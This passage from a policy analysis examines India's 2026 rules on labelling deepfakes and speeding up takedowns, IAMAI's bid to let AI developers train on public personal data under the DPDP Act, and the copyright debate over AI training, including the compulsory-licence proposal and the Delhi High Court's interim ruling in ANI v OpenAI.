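| Definition | Anything made or altered by computer that reasonably appears authentic | No special regime for synthetic content | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events, with routine edits exempt |
| Label size | 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of the audio | No mandatory labels yet | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Verification | Large platforms check users' declarations | No duty to verify every post | Duty kept |
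| Takedown after an official order | No change from 36 hours | None reported | 3 hours |

The new definition answers most of IAMAI's complaint. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it covers only audio and visual content that appears real and portrays people or events in a way viewers could take for real. Text on its own is no longer included. The rules also exclude, among other things, good-faith colour adjustment and noise reduction that don't misrepresent the content, according to another firm, Freshfields. These two exclusions closely match IAMAI's examples.

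The ministry also dropped the 10% label, as MyIndMakers' *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* reported. It kept the permanent metadata requirement but limited it to what is technically feasible, which partly addresses IAMAI's point about immature technology.

IAMAI lost on verification, as large platforms still have to collect declarations and check them. Companies that offer AI tools must also use filters to stop people making certain kinds of unlawful content, which adds to the technical work that IAMAI had called premature.

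The shorter takedown deadline was a surprise. Intermediaries now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or the government orders them to. For complaints about sensitive content such as nudity or impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two, as a junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament in August (Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026)). These limits apply to ordinary content as well as deepfakes.

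Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video needs it removed quickly, because other people may copy it within hours. But three hours leaves little time to check whether an order is lawful or describes the content correctly. A large platform can keep lawyers and moderators on duty all night, while a small one may have to remove the content first and check in the morning. The two-hour limit is riskier in one respect, because it can start with a private complaint that no court or official has looked at.

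IAMAI's reaction to the final rules is unclear. CCIA's *Explainer on Indias 2026 Amendments to the IT Rules* (2026) complained that the October draft had dealt mainly with synthetic content and contained none of the new deadlines, and that companies then had only ten days to prepare. The complaint was fair, because the ministry had consulted the public on labels and then used the same rules to change the requirements for removing all unlawful content.

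### Labels throughout a video

The February rules require a label with "prominent visibility" but don't specify how long it must stay on screen. On April 21, 2026, two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed requiring a "continuous and clearly visible display" for the whole duration of the content, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). A notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The ministry added the change to the package that contained draft Rule 3(4), on advisories.

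The ministry's reason was that platforms had not complied well enough with the February rules, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over ‘unsatisfactory compliance’* (2026). A continuous label would help viewers who start a video halfway through or see a clip cut from a longer one. But it wouldn't help with videos that carry no label. If compliance was poor because platforms couldn't recognise AI content, as IAMAI had warned they couldn't, a longer label wouldn't solve that problem.

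SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* questioned whether any label could be permanent, since people can remove watermarks and get around metadata. Fraudsters will probably do so while honest creators leave their labels on, which might lead viewers to trust unlabelled videos more than they should.

Industry critics were concerned about the cost to creators, the effect on creative work and feasibility, according to JSA's *Continuous AI labelling norms to raise compliance bar, costs* (2026). IAMAI and others objected to the wider package, but it's unclear what IAMAI said about the label. The consumer group CUTS International had already brought up the position of small businesses in its comments on the 2025 draft (Banerjee, 2025, in *Comments on the Draft amendments to Information Technology Rules, 2021*).

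The cost of a continuous label depends on what "content" means. If an AI tool makes an entire video, it can add a small caption automatically at almost no expense. A ten-minute documentary with a 20-second AI reconstruction is harder to label. If the label has to appear only during the reconstruction, someone must mark where it begins and ends, which is a bigger burden for a person working alone than for a studio. If the label has to stay up throughout, it will mislead viewers about the other nine minutes and 40 seconds.

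The ministry doesn't appear to have adopted the change by early December 2026. In August a government official said the ministry might notify the rule on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). If it does, it may not need the label amendment, because it could send platforms a written clarification that a label is "prominent" only if it stays on screen throughout. A platform that ignored the clarification would risk losing its safe harbour.

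## What does IAMAI want the law to allow in training AI?

IAMAI wants companies to be free to train AI models on personal data that is already public, whoever published it. It asked MeitY for this in August 2025, although two large members, Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed. IAMAI has no known public position on whether developers should be allowed to train on copyrighted works without paying.

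### Public data under the DPDP Act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) is India's general data protection law. It calls a company that decides why and how to use someone's personal data a *data fiduciary*, and the company normally needs that person's consent. The Act lists some uses that don't need consent, such as some employment purposes, but AI training isn't one of them.

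Under Section 3(c)(ii), the Act does not apply to data that the person concerned has made public or caused to become public, or to data that someone else published because Indian law required it. The section has no separate rule for AI training datasets, as India Briefing points out, so a developer has to apply the same two tests as anyone else.

Suppose Meera writes on her public blog that she has epilepsy. She published the fact herself, so a developer can copy the post and train on it without asking her. If a friend mentions her epilepsy in a public post, the exemption doesn't apply, because Meera didn't post it herself and no law required the friend to. A newspaper report about her illness usually isn't exempt either. But if Meera gave the newspaper an interview, she arguably caused the publication, and the report may be exempt.

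A developer collects such pages with a crawler, a program that copies websites in bulk. The crawler saves the text and address of each page, but these don't show whether Meera agreed to its publication. Even a post written in the first person may come from a fake account. Someone could investigate one page by hand, but not the billions used to train a large model.

The Act exempts what people post publicly about themselves, but the wording of the exemption doesn't cover remarks about friends, relatives and colleagues, which public profiles often include. Some lawyers see less of a problem, and the International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* makes the broader claim that datasets scraped from public web pages or public social media profiles fall outside the Act.

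### The August 2025 submission

Nagar (2025) quoted from a copy of IAMAI's submission in *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training*. IAMAI also issued a statement with its main points, according to *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (The Week, 2025).

IAMAI said it was "practically unfeasible" for AI companies to work out whether people had voluntarily published all their publicly accessible personal data. It said the second test, whether data was published under a legal duty, was also difficult to apply because such data may resurface elsewhere long afterwards. For example, a company might have to disclose a director's name and address in an official filing, and a commercial directory might then copy them. The directory had no legal duty to publish them, so it is unclear whether a developer can use its copy.

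IAMAI asked MeitY to amend the Act to remove barriers to training or fine-tuning models (training existing models further for a particular purpose) on public personal data. Because an amendment would take time, it also proposed an interim exemption under Section 17(5). Within five years of the Act's commencement, the government can use this section to exempt classes of companies from parts of the Act for a set period, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. IAMAI's proposed exemption would cover only public data processed solely for training or fine-tuning.

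IAMAI describes a real problem, but its proposed exemption is broader than necessary. It complained that developers can't tell who published what, which is a reason to relax the consent requirement. As quoted, though, it asked for an exemption from "the Act's provisions" in general, which also include duties to keep data secure and to correct or erase it on request. A developer can perform at least some of these duties without knowing who first published the data. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* suggests a middle course, requiring companies that use public data to keep reasonable security safeguards and disclose the categories of data they train on.

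The exemption might also have lasting effects, even if brief. A company could train a model while the exemption was in force and keep selling the model afterward. Removing one person's details from a trained model is much harder than deleting them from a database.

#### Competitiveness and start-ups

IAMAI argued that the United States and China had made a "concerted effort" to reduce the burden of data protection on AI companies, and that Indian companies could become less competitive. The American comparison is fair because the United States has no general federal privacy law. China is a weaker example. Its personal information law lets companies use data that others have lawfully disclosed about a person, which is more generous than India's exemption, but the use must stay within a reasonable scope and the person can refuse it.

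The DPDP Act also applies to foreign companies that process data to offer services in India. An American developer with Indian customers might therefore face the same rules as an Indian one, if the government can enforce them abroad. In *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act's Exemption For AI Training*, Bansal (2025) objected that presenting the issue as one of national competitiveness avoided "deeper questions".

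IAMAI also said that restrictions would hurt start-ups and smaller companies most. This is plausible, because Google and Meta have a lot of data from their own users, while a new company may have little besides the open web. But the large companies also scrape the web, and the exemption would have covered them too. If start-ups were the main concern, IAMAI could have asked for an exemption limited to companies below a certain size.

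#### The members who disagreed

The submission stated that Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, and Culver Max, which runs Sony's Indian television channels, had "divergent views from those expressed in this document". Their reasons aren't public, and they may not have objected to the same thing. Jio may have less to gain than a start-up from free use of the web because it has data on hundreds of millions of customers, and Culver Max may dislike any suggestion that public material is free to train on, but these are guesses.

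### The case for keeping consent

Privacy advocates have criticised the existing exemption as too broad. Kaur and Thakare, two law students in Bengaluru, call it a massive loophole and argue that it fails the test in the *Puttaswamy* judgment of 2017, in which the Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy. Under that test, a limit on privacy must have a basis in law and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. Kaur and Thakare argue that the exemption is too vague to provide that legal basis and too sweeping to be proportionate.

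Their criticism applies even to Meera's own blog post. She may have written it years ago for a few dozen readers, with no idea that a company might use it to build a commercial product. A model might later repeat information from the post to a stranger, perhaps an employer, who would never have found it.

IAMAI's amendment would raise a more serious problem by extending the exemption to data about people who never chose to publish it. The exemption would then cover the friend's post about Meera's epilepsy. It might also cover a customer database that a hacker had put online, unless the amendment excluded unlawfully published data. The reports of IAMAI's submission mention no such exclusion.

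Still, a strict consent rule would nearly ban training on web data, since a developer can't realistically contact everyone mentioned on the pages it uses. A better compromise might let developers use lawfully published data but require them to filter out sensitive details, such as health records and identity numbers, and to act on complaints about personal information in a model's output.

### The final rules

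MeitY notified the final DPDP Rules in November 2025. According to the Law School Policy Review (2026), the rules don't define "made publicly available" or deal with scraping, and nothing in them suggests that the Act's separate exemption for research and statistics would normally cover large-scale AI training.

The rules neither narrowed the exemption, as its critics had hoped, nor gave developers the certainty IAMAI had asked for. MeitY couldn't have widened the exemption through the rules, because it is part of the Act, which only Parliament can amend. The government can grant an exemption under Section 17(5) by notification alone, but it doesn't appear to have done so for AI training.

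The Act's main duties, including consent, are due to take effect in May 2027, 18 months after the rules. A company that trained a model on scraped personal data before then would still need an exemption or a legal ground to keep the dataset after that date, because storing personal data counts as processing it.

### Copyright: a free exception or a paid licence

Training a model on the same web pages also raises a copyright question, because it normally involves copying them, and India's Copyright Act of 1957 gives the owner of a work control over copying. The government has considered two main ways to let developers train without asking each owner. The first is an exception for *text and data mining* (TDM), the use of software to find patterns in large collections of works. Developers could then train without paying on any work they had lawful access to, although some versions let owners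 opt out. The second is a *compulsory licence*, under which owners couldn't refuse but would receive royalties.

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees copyright policy, set up a committee on the question in April 2025. In DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper published that December, the committee chose the compulsory licence. Most of the technology companies it consulted had wanted a TDM exception with no opt-out, while the media groups all wanted voluntary licences.

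| Option | Can owners refuse? | Do developers pay? | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM exception | No | No | Most technology companies consulted |
| TDM exception with opt-out | Yes, by opting out | No | Nasscom |
| Compulsory licence | No | Yes, at a rate set by the government | Most of the committee, MeitY |
| Voluntary licence | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated price | Media groups |

#### How the royalties would work

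A government committee would set the royalty as a percentage of a developer's gross global revenue from the AI system. The paper doesn't propose a rate, but at 1%, for example, a developer that earned ₹1,000 crore a year from its model would owe ₹10 crore. If half of its training data were its own, the payment would fall to about ₹5 crore. Developers of existing models would have to pay too.

A new non-profit body would collect the money and divide it among organisations for each class of work, such as music or literature. Those organisations would pay the owners who had registered their works.

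MeitY supported the plan but wanted only companies above a minimum revenue to pay royalties. The committee rejected the minimum because a start-up with little revenue would owe little. This is true, but companies would owe royalties on revenue even when they made a loss, as young AI companies often do.

The registration requirement also weakens the committee's case against an opt-out. The committee argued that small creators often wouldn't know they could opt out, but many of the same creators wouldn't know to register either, and they would receive nothing. The paper also sketches a payment method that would give 60% of the money to "high value" works, scored on measures such as web traffic and awards.

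#### Nasscom's dissent

Nasscom, which had members on the committee, dissented in August 2025. It wanted a text and data mining (TDM) exception for commercial and non-commercial training, provided that the developer had lawful access to the works and met a good-faith test about their source. Under its proposal, owners could opt out with a machine-readable notice on open websites, or through contract terms for material behind a paywall or login. Nasscom argued that copyright exists to stop unfair copying and sharing of expression, whereas training is "incidental, non-expressive and computational". It also called the compulsory fee a "tax or levy on innovation", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

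Other groups took similar positions. *India* (2025), a letter from the American software lobby BSA, warned that models trained only on small licensed collections might reproduce the biases of those collections. This is a good reason to give developers access to more works, but a compulsory licence would also provide that access. *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, favoured an opt-out for public material and commercial deals for proprietary datasets. CCIA (2026) warned against overly prescriptive licensing mandates.

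#### Publishers, music and film

Media companies objected to losing control as well as money. The News Broadcasters & Digital Association told the committee that AI summaries compete directly with the news reports they draw on, and that those reports earn most of their money soon after publication. The Digital News Publishers Association pointed out that an owner has no good way to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out. The Indian Music Industry wanted to keep the existing law and negotiate licences in the market, and the Motion Picture Association took much the same view.

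IMPF (2025), which represents independent music publishers, argued that a broad exception for text and data mining would break an international trade agreement. The agreement allows exceptions to copyright only in "special cases", and IMPF said commercial training on the whole internet could hardly be one.

Voluntary licences are practical for large catalogues, and OpenAI has signed them with several foreign publishers. They are much less practical for the blogs, forum posts and photographs that make up much of the web, because a developer would have to find and negotiate with each owner.

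#### IAMAI's place in the debate

An annex to the working paper lists IAMAI between Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. This suggests that the committee regarded IAMAI as part of the technology industry, but it does not show which option IAMAI preferred.

IAMAI's members would find it difficult to agree on a position. Google, Meta and Amazon would gain from being able to train AI on copyrighted work for free, while members that own films, programmes or news would lose a possible source of income. Culver Max sent the committee its own submission, although that alone doesn't prove a split within IAMAI.

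### The Delhi ruling and the delayed second paper

In July 2026 the Delhi High Court gave developers much of what they had wanted from a copyright exception, at least for now. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles and asked for an interim injunction. Justice Amit Bansal refused, Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge held provisionally, on the facts of the case, that OpenAI's training fell within Section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which permits fair dealing for purposes such as private use and research. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a large language model infringes copyright.

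The judge reasoned that developing such a model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. This is a strong objection to voluntary licensing but a weak one to the committee's plan, which would require only one licence and one annual payment from a developer.

The ruling drew criticism for stretching the law. Verma, in *Has “private use” become an AI safe harbour?*, regards the extension of Section 52(1)(a) to commercial training as the ruling's most consequential part. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers not to read too much into an interim order. The final judgment could still go against OpenAI, and a court might view another developer's conduct differently. But while the order stands, technology companies have less reason to accept a compulsory royalty.

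The government has made little visible progress since it published the working paper. BestMediaInfo's *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6* reported that it had extended the deadline for comments to February 6, 2026. The committee had promised a second paper, on whether copyright protects AI-generated works, within about two months of the first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it still wasn't ready in early October. In December 2025 a senior official had given the government three years to change the copyright law, according to another report carried by LexisNexis (2025), so developers may have to rely on the courts until late 2028.
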